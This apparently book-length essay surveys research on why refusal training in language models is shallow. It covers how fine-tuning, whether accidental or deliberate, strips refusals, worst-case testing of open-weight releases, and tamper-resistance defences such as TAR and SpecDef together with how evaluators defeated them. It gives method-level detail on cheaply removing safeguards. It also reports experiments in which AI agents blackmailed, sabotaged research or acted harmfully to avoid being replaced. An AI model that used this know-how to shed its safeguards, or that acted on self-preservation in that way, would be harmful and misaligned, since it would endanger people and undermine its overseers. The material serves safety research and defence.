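Qi and colleagues argue that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and they call such training *shallow*. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

The researchers then tested the base versions of these models, which had gone through pretraining but no refusal training. Llama's base model gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the instructions, and Gemma's to 85.4 percent. When the researchers made each reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figures dropped to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who open this way don't usually go on to help. Training therefore only has to make such an opening likely to make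 a model look safe.

To test whether trained models take this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models' predictions at each token of a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can therefore make the whole answer very unlikely by bringing the first factor close to zero, without changing the second.

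Standard training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reward-based training, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one.

The researchers tested this explanation by further training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the missing kind of example, using 256 texts in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, along with ordinary requests. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully in 42.1 percent of cases and the retrained one in 2.8 percent. With forty tokens, the figures were 57.0 and 4.5 percent. The retraining hardly reduced the model's general usefulness. The new model still became more harmful when the researchers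 deliberately fine-tuned it on harmful examples, though often less so than the original. A model that can refuse partway through a harmful reply can therefore still lose its refusals under further training, and people use the word "shallow" for both problems.

Both models are now old and small, but papers from 2026 still start from the same diagnosis. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to how models generate text: each new token has to fit the text so far, so a reply that starts as an answer tends to continue as one. The paper's account also implies weaknesses that don't involve the opening words.

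Other work shows that developers can avoid this shallowness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) organised preference training into stages and compared the result with standard DPO on three models. The staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead uses a model that assesses the conversation before it commits to a decision. The changes from training then spread over the assessment and peak near the decision. Shallowness therefore seems to result from how developers usually train models, and refusal training doesn't inevitably produce it.

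### Recognising harm and declining

Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal activity, have found that refusal depends on a small part of that activity. *Minionese* (2026) credits the finding to Arditi and colleagues in 2024 and describes later studies that complicate it. One complication, reported in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), is that different kinds of refusal share a core but also have parts specific to each kind, so declining a dangerous request differs internally from declining one that is too vague.

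A second complication is that recognizing a harmful request and declining it appear to be separate processes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds the same separation in models that reason before they reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that the internal signs of recognition grow clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, at least when researchers look for them at the markers that normally open the model's turn. So a model may still be registering the harm after it has passed the point where it would usually have refused.

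This suggests that the first-words finding reflects a weak connection more than ignorance on the model's part. Latour's mechanic could start the car by disconnecting the belt from the ignition, and the belt's sensor would still have worked. The comparison has limits, though. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that the evidence comes from selected models and settings. That evidence supports the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, but not that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end or that later training changes only a model's style.

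### The pull of pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this fragility to the amounts of data used in training. Pretraining uses vastly more text than any later stage, and they argue that a disturbed model tends to revert towards what it learned from the larger body of data, a tendency they call *elasticity*.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. A model of limited size has to share its capacity among all its training data, and it gets the most out of that capacity by favouring the largest set. Suppose someone adds a small third dataset to a large pretraining set and a smaller alignment set. The model then fits both of the original sets less well, but at very different rates:

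$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, and $l$ and $k$ are the sizes of the new dataset and the pretraining data, each relative to the alignment data. $\Theta$ means "grows in proportion to". If there is a thousand times as much pretraining data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the soft spring stretches much more than the stiff one.

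The theorem is heavily idealised. It assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which the researchers call its main theoretical limitation. It also treats the model as if it had learned from all three datasets at once, but developers train on them in sequence. Refusal training comes late in that sequence, and the latest training may have an influence out of proportion to its size.

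In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on the replies of later ones, and later versions on the replies of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier replies gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by about 0.1 to 30 percent, so returning to an earlier state was easier than moving on. But the experiment didn't vary the amount of pretraining data, and returning might be easier for reasons unrelated to that amount.

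A second experiment measured how quickly models revert to their earlier behaviour. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel test with positive and negative film reviews. The models with more safe training did better at first, but they declined faster and ended up worse before levelling off. This suggests that developers may not be able to strengthen refusals simply by adding examples. It also fits slightly awkwardly with the spring comparison, in which a larger alignment set should act as a stiffer spring. Ji and colleagues explain the fast drop by arguing that the further training moves a model from its pretrained state, the more strongly it tends to return.

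The most direct test of the proposed cause used TinyLlama, whose makers released versions from several points in pretraining. Among versions trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, those trained on more tokens reverted faster. This agrees with the theory, but the range is narrow and the model is very small.

Later work suggests that the damage from fine-tuning depends on which examples are used as well as how many. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts the elasticity account but finds that some examples push a model back much more than others, especially those that differ most from what the trained model would have predicted.

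### Teaching the reasons

If refusal training is weak partly because it teaches a response without the reasons for it, developers could try to teach the reasons too. Anthropic explains its reasoning throughout the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, because it wants Claude to understand and ideally agree with it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's Model Spec around five values, so that models can use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

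Anthropic has some evidence that this works. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Claude in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant passed up such opportunities lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered it to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users who faced ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

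Kutasov and colleagues also think that models fall back on pretraining, but unlike in Ji and colleagues' study, nobody had retrained the model, Claude, to misbehave. They hypothesize that Claude met a situation its safety training hadn't covered and continued the scene as a story about an AI, much as stories in its pretraining data might have gone. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The developer's norm therefore seems to have been attached partly to the character of Claude.

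The same training examples may teach a model different norms, depending on what it was trained on beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents appealed to affordability, and the second's to American values. Both copies then received identical training to prefer, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in fields such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

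The researchers then tested the method on two Qwen models in scenarios where an AI agent learns that its company may replace it and could do harm to prevent this. Documents explaining the specification, followed by example conversations, cut harmful behaviour from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. Examples with written reasoning but no documents left it at 48 and 14 percent. But with enough of these examples, the second model did about as well without the documents.

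Li and colleagues also compared explanations with more detailed rules. Models trained on rules alone sometimes reinterpreted them to justify doing harm. In one Qwen model, explaining the reasons for the rules reduced the rate of such reinterpretation from 20 to 2 percent, while adding sub-rules of the same length reduced it to 12 percent.

These experiments measure how an AI agent behaves under pressure, so the results may not carry over to whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. They also provide more evidence about unfamiliar situations than about hostile retraining. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived further training, but Anthropic designed that training to make the model less harmful. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to remove its refusals will train it in the opposite direction.

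## How much refusal survives when others retrain the model?

People retrain open-weight models for ordinary reasons, such as turning a general chatbot into a customer service assistant, and developers encourage it. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026), for a large open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, advises against using the model in fields such as medicine or law without further fine-tuning, testing and human oversight. Someone who follows this advice may weaken the model's refusals without meaning to. Other people retrain a model specifically to remove its refusals. Accidental damage usually leaves a good part of the refusals in place, while deliberate removal can leave almost none.

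### Losing refusals by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were among the first to show, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that well-meant training can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned two then-current chat models, the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune. They used Alpaca (about 52,000 examples) and Dolly (about 15,000), two public collections of everyday instructions and helpful replies. They trained each model for one pass through the data, using the officially recommended settings for Llama.

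To measure the damage, the researchers gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5, and they counted the share with the worst grade. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this share rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent after training on Alpaca and from 4.5 to 23.9 percent after Dolly. For Llama, it rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent after Alpaca and from 0.6 to 12.1 percent after Dolly. After training on a third dataset, which teaches a model to discuss images, Llama's share rose from zero to 18.8 percent.

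Most harmful instructions still did not produce the worst kind of reply, but those about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently produced it more often than others. Mixing 500 example refusals into the Alpaca training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of such replies from 31.8 to 19.7 percent, still well above its rate before retraining. Using 1,000 did no better.

The effect persists in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 retrained versions of eight open models, using only 1,600 harmless examples for each. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points, their threshold for weakened refusal.

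How much refusal survived depended heavily on the training data. The main experiment covered seven models and used a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs and training on Dolly in 18 of 21, with a median rise in compliance of 22 points for each. Coding instructions weakened refusals in 15 of 21 runs. Maths word problems and medical exam questions mostly did not weaken them, although the maths problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, originally declined to explain how to rob a bank. It still declined after training on the maths problems, but began listing steps after training on Alpaca.

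| Model | Study | Harmful answers before | After training on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qi and colleagues | 4.5–5.5% | 23.9–31.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Qi and colleagues | 0.3–0.6% | 12.1–16.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cao and colleagues | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% |
| Ministral-8B | Cao and colleagues | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cao and colleagues | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% |
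| Qwen3-32B | Cao and colleagues | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% |

The older study counted only replies with the worst grade and the newer one counted any reply that complied, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign in them that the problem has shrunk. Llama-3.1-8B lost a large part of its refusals after training on a small fraction of the data that Qi and colleagues had used on its predecessor. When Cao and colleagues updated all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, instead of a small set of added weights, compliance reached 41 to 84 percent. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists four other papers, from 2024 and 2025, that also found that ordinary data weakened safety training.

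Some models kept more of their refusal than others. Google's Gemma-3-12B stayed within eight points of its original compliance in five of its nine runs on instruction data, and Qwen3-32B lost less refusal than the 8-billion-weight version. Size may help, but the researchers tested nothing above 32 billion weights, and Inkling has 975 billion. When they repeated a run and changed only the random starting conditions, compliance moved by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so one good result doesn't guarantee that the next run will be safe.

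Refusals also weakened early in retraining. Cao and colleagues tested one run of each kind during training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 points, out of an eventual 22, after an eighth of the training, or about 200 examples.

They also tested whether the retrained models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model, they fitted a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to tell the two apart, then applied it unchanged to the retrained versions. At the end of the request, the classifier worked about as well as before in all 138 retrained models, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. At the last token before the reply begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38 percent of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened,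 compared with 87 percent in those whose refusals had held. This agrees with the earlier evidence that recognising a harmful request and declining it are separate processes. It doesn't prove that the shrinking gap causes the compliance. The classifier was also less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources.

In Akrich's terms, people who weaken refusals by accident still subscribe to the developer's script, in which users fine-tune the model. But the script also depends on users being able to change the behaviour they care about and leave the rest as it was. Often they can't, as though fitting a roof rack could disconnect a car's seat-belt interlock.

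Users may not notice the erosion, either. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that turns a model into a chatbot for high school students, trusts the developer's safety training, and ends up with one that gives harmful answers. Tse and colleagues accordingly class this kind of erosion as an accident rather than misuse. A careful company can retest the model with harmful requests after retraining. Cao and colleagues suggest also applying a classifier like theirs, which can rank retrained versions of the same model by how much refusal they have lost, without having them generate any answers.

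### Removing refusals on purpose

Deliberately removing refusal takes very little data. Qi and colleagues needed ten examples, and less than 20 cents in fees, to raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of worst-grade replies from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. With Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples raised it from 0.3 to 50 percent in five updates to the weights, and fifty or a hundred raised it to about 80 percent. The models' developers had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training.

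As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's checks on customers' training data did not stop any of these jobs. The research organisation FAR.AI's *Jailbreak-Tuning* suggests that hosted models still had this weakness later. After fine-tuning, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic complied fully with requests for help with serious crimes, and newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones.

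The provider of a hosted model can respond to harmful retraining, for example by adding refusals to a customer's training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals into a set of 100 harmful examples, 23.0 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies received the worst grade, compared with 91.8 percent without the refusals. Nobody can make someone who retrains an open-weight model at home add refusals.

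A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse techniques meant to protect open-weight models. Many users don't need to do this themselves because others already have. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Does the model still work?

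A safeguard can still protect people when the refusal rate is near zero, if removing the safeguard also ruins the model. Whoever removed it would have a model that complies with every request but can't do much. The solar lighting kit had this kind of protection by accident, because one wrong connection could ruin it. Diesel pickups don't have it, because they run at least as well without their emission controls.

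Retraining can remove almost all of a model's refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used only mild adjustments to the training to bring the refusals of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b close to zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *Jailbreak-Tuning* reaches a similar conclusion and advises policymakers to treat the release of any model that people can fine-tune as the release of an equally capable "evil twin".

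If refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins, retraining can remove refusal without disturbing much else, so it isn't surprising that the model's abilities survive. Clumsy retraining can still damage them. When Qi and colleagues trained for more passes over Alpaca, the share of harmful replies didn't keep rising, probably because the model got worse at answering harmful requests as well. Someone with more skill can avoid this damage.

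### Testing the worst case before release

When refusals are this easy to remove and the model's abilities stay intact, a developer deciding whether to release a model learns little from how often it refuses. Recent open-weight releases had still reported refusal rates. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, objected that these rates describe the released model, whereas a determined attacker will use an altered one. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, they therefore assumed that attackers would remove its refusals and tested what it could do without them.

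They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a great deal of further training. The team then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's most effective training methods. Besides the version that no longer refused, they trained two others to be as capable as possible, one in biology with access to a web browser and one in cybersecurity with practice hacking challenges.

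The team compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models. The last comparison mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

A refusal can hide much of what a model is able to do. In one biology test, the released model scored zero on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it declined to answer them. After retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. However, it stayed below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data specifically to address that weakness.

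The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, an outside organisation, ran four more tests, on which the model performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though some of its leads were within the margin of error.

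Retraining changed little in cybersecurity because the original model had never refused these tasks, and most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time poorly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. No version scored higher than o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues thought the model might add slightly to what open-weight models could already do in biology, and their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

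The test probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over the other open-weight models, because the team didn't retrain those models. It may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, since the team used fairly small datasets and simple tools. A determined attacker might find a better method, and experiments can't easily establish a true worst case.

Wallace and colleagues also point out that a series of releases could each add very little to what is already available, yet together bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. Developers therefore need to consider a model's absolute capability as well as how much it adds. They expected that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace, so their finding about gpt-oss can't be assumed to hold for its successors.

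Thinking Machines Lab has since run a similar test. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that the company fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version before release to find their worst-case capabilities, using a framework it credits to OpenAI. Inkling's model card mentions variants with their refusals suppressed in its coverage of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. But the card is much less informative than OpenAI's study. It reports that the released model scored 98.6 percent on StrongREJECT, a test of refusals, but gives no scores for the variants with suppressed refusals, so readers can't make the most important comparison, between those variants and the released model.

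Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, which argues that developers should set more cautious triggers in pre-release capability tests when they plan to publish the weights. Outsiders can also run worst-case tests, but they must wait for the release unless the developer gives them earlier access. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports such tests on models trained on biological sequences, and finds that fine-tuning might recover abilities that developers had tried to leave out.

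### Cost and skill

Refusal training is cheap to remove. Qi and colleagues paid a tiny fraction of what pickup owners spent to remove emission controls, although that fee leaves out the cost of the researchers' time and of the equipment, which belonged to OpenAI.

Equipment costs much more for the largest models. Just running Inkling at full precision takes 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips or eight of the newer B300, and a compressed version takes half as many. Fine-tuning generally needs more memory than running a model. Thinking Machines Lab rents out fine-tuning on its own machines, which saves customers this expense, but anyone who doesn't want the company watching needs other hardware.

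The skill required is also low, at least for small models. People who fine-tune a model only to get a better assistant can remove a good part of its refusals by accident. Removing nearly all of them requires the ability to run a fine-tuning job, while using an altered copy requires only the ability to download and run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. Refusal training alone is a very weak obstacle to such attackers.

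Making an altered model better at causing harm is considerably harder. Wallace and colleagues think a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of their biology data, and their cybersecurity training barely improved the model's performance despite OpenAI's expertise. After retraining, gpt-oss was limited only by its capabilities, which refusal training had not reduced.

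## Can a safeguard be made to resist retraining?

The loss that developers minimise in refusal training has no term for what happens to the model after release. One remedy is to add one. Before publishing the weights, a developer can retrain a copy of the model for harm, as an attacker might, see how the copy behaves, and adjust the original so that the same retraining would achieve less. The designers of the 1974 seat-belt interlock also planned for drivers who would try to get around it.

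### Training against simulated tampering

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) developed a prominent method of this kind, TAR ("Tampering Attack Resistance"). They assumed an opponent who has the weights and can fine-tune them freely, but has only enough computing power for perhaps 500 updates, or *steps*. They excluded opponents willing to spend a large part of the original pretraining cost, because those opponents could train their own model without safeguards.

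The method has two stages. In the first, the developer adds an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to be durable. Tamirisa and colleagues mainly used a form of unlearning, in which they trained the model until its internal activity on hazardous text resembled random noise. In the second stage, they tried to make this safeguard harder to remove by repeating a cycle 750 times:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as a modifier might. This is the *inner loop*. The data and settings vary from one simulated attack to the next.
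2. Check how much of the safeguard is left in the copy.
3. Check how well the original model still handles harmless text.
4. Discard the copy and change the original's weights slightly to improve both results. This is the *outer loop*.

The fourth step is the hardest because the developer needs to know how a small change in the original weights would affect the copy after 64 steps of retraining, and working this out exactly may not be feasible. TAR therefore treats the 64 steps as a fixed shift in the weights. It finds the change that would improve the copy and makes that change to the original.

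The whole procedure looks for weights that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\;L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights that the developer will release, and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$.
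- $\mathbb{E}_a$ is an average over the simulated attacks, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ an average over harmless texts $x$.
- $L_{\text{TR}}$, the tamper-resistance loss, is low if the safeguard still works in the attacked copy.
- $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text.
- $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's internal activity on text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ is the same activity before the second stage began. The squared distance between them penalises changes in how the model processes harmless text.
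- $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set the importance of durability and ability. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. An earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply during the first few steps and then fell again. They got better results by rewarding *entropy*, which is high when a model assigns similar probabilities to many possible next words. The simulated attacks then failed throughout. For the version of TAR that protects refusals, they used the DPO loss from ordinary refusal training but calculated it on the attacked copy.

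### What TAR achieved and what it cost

To test TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model in 26 ways for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, with a default of 500 steps. They then gave it questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge in the three fields. Guessing would get 25 percent right. The questions aren't hazardous, but a model that can't answer them presumably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too.

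| Field | WMDP score, no defence | WMDP score, TAR after tampering | General ability, no defence | General ability, TAR before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The four other methods in the comparison ended between 61 and 66 percent in biology, so TAR looked like a large advance. It also reduced general ability by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The ability test is also multiple-choice, so a model can score points by guessing, which makes this loss more serious than it may seem. In biology, the model lost about 30 percent of its margin over guessing before anyone had tampered with it.

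Results also varied widely around the 35.2 percent average. Most of the 26 biology attacks left the model scoring close to chance, but four brought it back to between 60 and 68 percent, nearly the level of the unprotected model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was sensitive to the kinds of attack used in its training, and thought developers could patch such gaps one at a time.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful replies succeeded 72.5 percent of the time with the ordinary model and 63.9 percent with the protected one (the paper's text gives 61.7). The protected model's rating for conversation also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

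### Other families of defence

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning, including TAR. The attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, and the survey sorts the defences by which of these they are meant to prevent. *Anchoring* defences, such as TAR, are meant to keep the model from becoming harmful. *Self-destruction* defences let it become harmful but are designed to make it lose its abilities in the process.

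Several anchoring methods work on the model's internal activity. RepNoise pushes the activity that accompanies harmful answers towards random noise, so that retraining has less structure to build on. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activity during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. Booster simulates one harmful update and penalises the model according to how much that update helped the attacker.

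The self-destruction methods are more varied. SEAM arranges the weights so that updates that improve harmful answers tend to worsen harmless ones. CTRAP simulates a harmful update and trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. SDD trains the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant answers. Anyone who later retrains it to answer those requests properly has to undo this behavior, and undoing it is meant to also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

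However, an attacker who ruins a model by retraining it loses less than the owner of a ruined solar lighting kit did, because the attacker still has the downloaded file and can start again.

### Making retraining slow

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, approached the problem through the mathematics of training. A training run lowers the loss in small steps, and how large those steps can safely be depends on how sharply the loss curves. The simplest case is a model with one weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}Lw^2$, where $L$ measures the curvature. With a step size of $\eta$, usually called the learning rate, each update gives

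$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta L)\,w$$

The weight approaches its best value, zero, only if the step size $\eta$ is smaller than $2/L$, where $L$ is the curvature. With a larger step size, it overshoots by more each time. If $L$ is a million, the step size has to be below two millionths, and Rosati and colleagues note that many language models stop learning at step sizes below about one millionth. If the curvature is high enough, any step size small enough to avoid this growing overshoot is too small for the model to learn.

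A developer can raise the curvature without changing what the model does. Suppose two consecutive layers each multiply their input by 1. Changing the first multiplier to 1,000 and the second to 0.001 leaves the output unchanged. But adding 0.001 to the second multiplier now doubles the output, whereas before it would have raised the output by only 0.1%. *Spectral deformation*, or SpecDef, applies this idea to a few of the model's weight matrices. It enlarges their largest *singular values*, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in particular directions, and inserts extra layers to compensate. This takes less than 15 seconds for a version of gpt-oss with 20 billion weights.

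Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier defences on Llama-3.1-8B, counting the training steps needed to reach a WMDP biology score of 60 percent at five learning rates. With TAR, the score stayed below 60 percent for the full run of about 500 steps at the lowest rate, but reached it after 66 to 126 steps at the other four. An unprotected model needed 10 to 30 steps at those four rates, though it started from a higher score. With SpecDef at a high setting, training ruined the model within about ten steps at every rate, which the researchers count as a success. SpecDef hardly changed the model's general ability before retraining.

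But SpecDef blocks all retraining, including the harmless kind. It would stop a company that wanted a customer service assistant as well as someone who wanted help with a weapon. The lighting kit's sealed parts similarly kept out repairers along with meddlers. Rosati and colleagues hope later versions can slow only certain kinds of training.

Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit on their own method. Any defence that slows training in this way can only hold back people who don't understand it, because a skilled person who has the weights can restore normal speed by making the model larger, and the computation needed grows only in proportion to the model's size. In a test on a small model with a very strong setting, this took about ten times as many weights as the protected version had, but each training step took less than three times as long. The theorem covers a broad class of methods,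 and the researchers conclude that lasting security will have to come from something other than slower training.

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) makes the related objection that if a defence only rescales the weights, anyone who has the file can inspect it, notice the imbalance and correct it. The paper favours training the obstacle into the model, so that even someone who knew how the defence worked would have to solve a hard optimisation problem to reverse it exactly.

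### Small changes in the test

How well any of these defences performs depends on who tests it and how. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined RepNoise and TAR, using the protected models that the defences' developers had released. Some of the team had shown in 2023 how easily fine-tuning removes refusals.

Qi and colleagues kept RepNoise's original code, data and settings, changing only the order of the training examples, which they let vary at random. They ran each test five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful attack run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama-2. The results for TAR were similar. In its published tests, two of three biology attacks failed completely and one partly succeeded. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the most successful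 run of each raised the score above 60 percent. The published results for both defences were genuine, since they fell within the range of the new ones, but they came from runs that happened to go well for the defence.

Other changes were just as minor. The attacks were more reliable with standard training software than with the developers' own code. Without any retraining, an early version of TAR scored about 25 percent on the biology questions in their usual format, but more than 45 percent when the researchers presented them as a chat and read the full answers. A second version fixed this but was overly cautious about harmless biology.

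Qi and colleagues also found that in the attacks TAR withstood, the first few updates were so large that they seem to have damaged the model. When training was stable at the start, the protection largely disappeared. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss to avoid this dependence on the first few steps, but TAR apparently still depended on them in a different way.

The most awkward result concerned what the defences had removed. Fine-tuning TAR on text unrelated to the supposedly unlearned material largely restored the biology score, and a hundred harmless examples did much the same to RepNoise. Neither dataset contained the missing information, so it must still have been in the model. (Filtering the pretraining data is a way to avoid this problem, because the model then has less to recover.)

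They also objected to how TAR's developers had summarised their results. An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 28 adversaries and up to 5,000 steps, while the published version claims resistance to 26 adversaries and hundreds of steps. Twenty of the 28 were variations of fine-tuning on a single dataset. Only two used a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that got past TAR, so it barely affected the average, even though an attacker needs only one method that works and can choose which to use.

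Qi and colleagues don't conclude that such defences are useless, but recommend that developers describe them the way testers describe safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools, and buyers can decide whether 15 minutes is enough.

### Twenty-one models under one test

Rating these defences requires a common test, but the researchers who proposed them had each chosen their own. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, ranging from fine-tuning on harmless data to deliberately removing refusals. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful while lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a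 tenth. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates replies from 0 to 1 by how fully and usefully they meet a harmful request.

Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of one Qwen model had fallen from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro. Even with the limit, all 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one kind of tampering. Most of the models had eight billion weights or fewer, but preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave harmfulness scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size offered no obvious protection.

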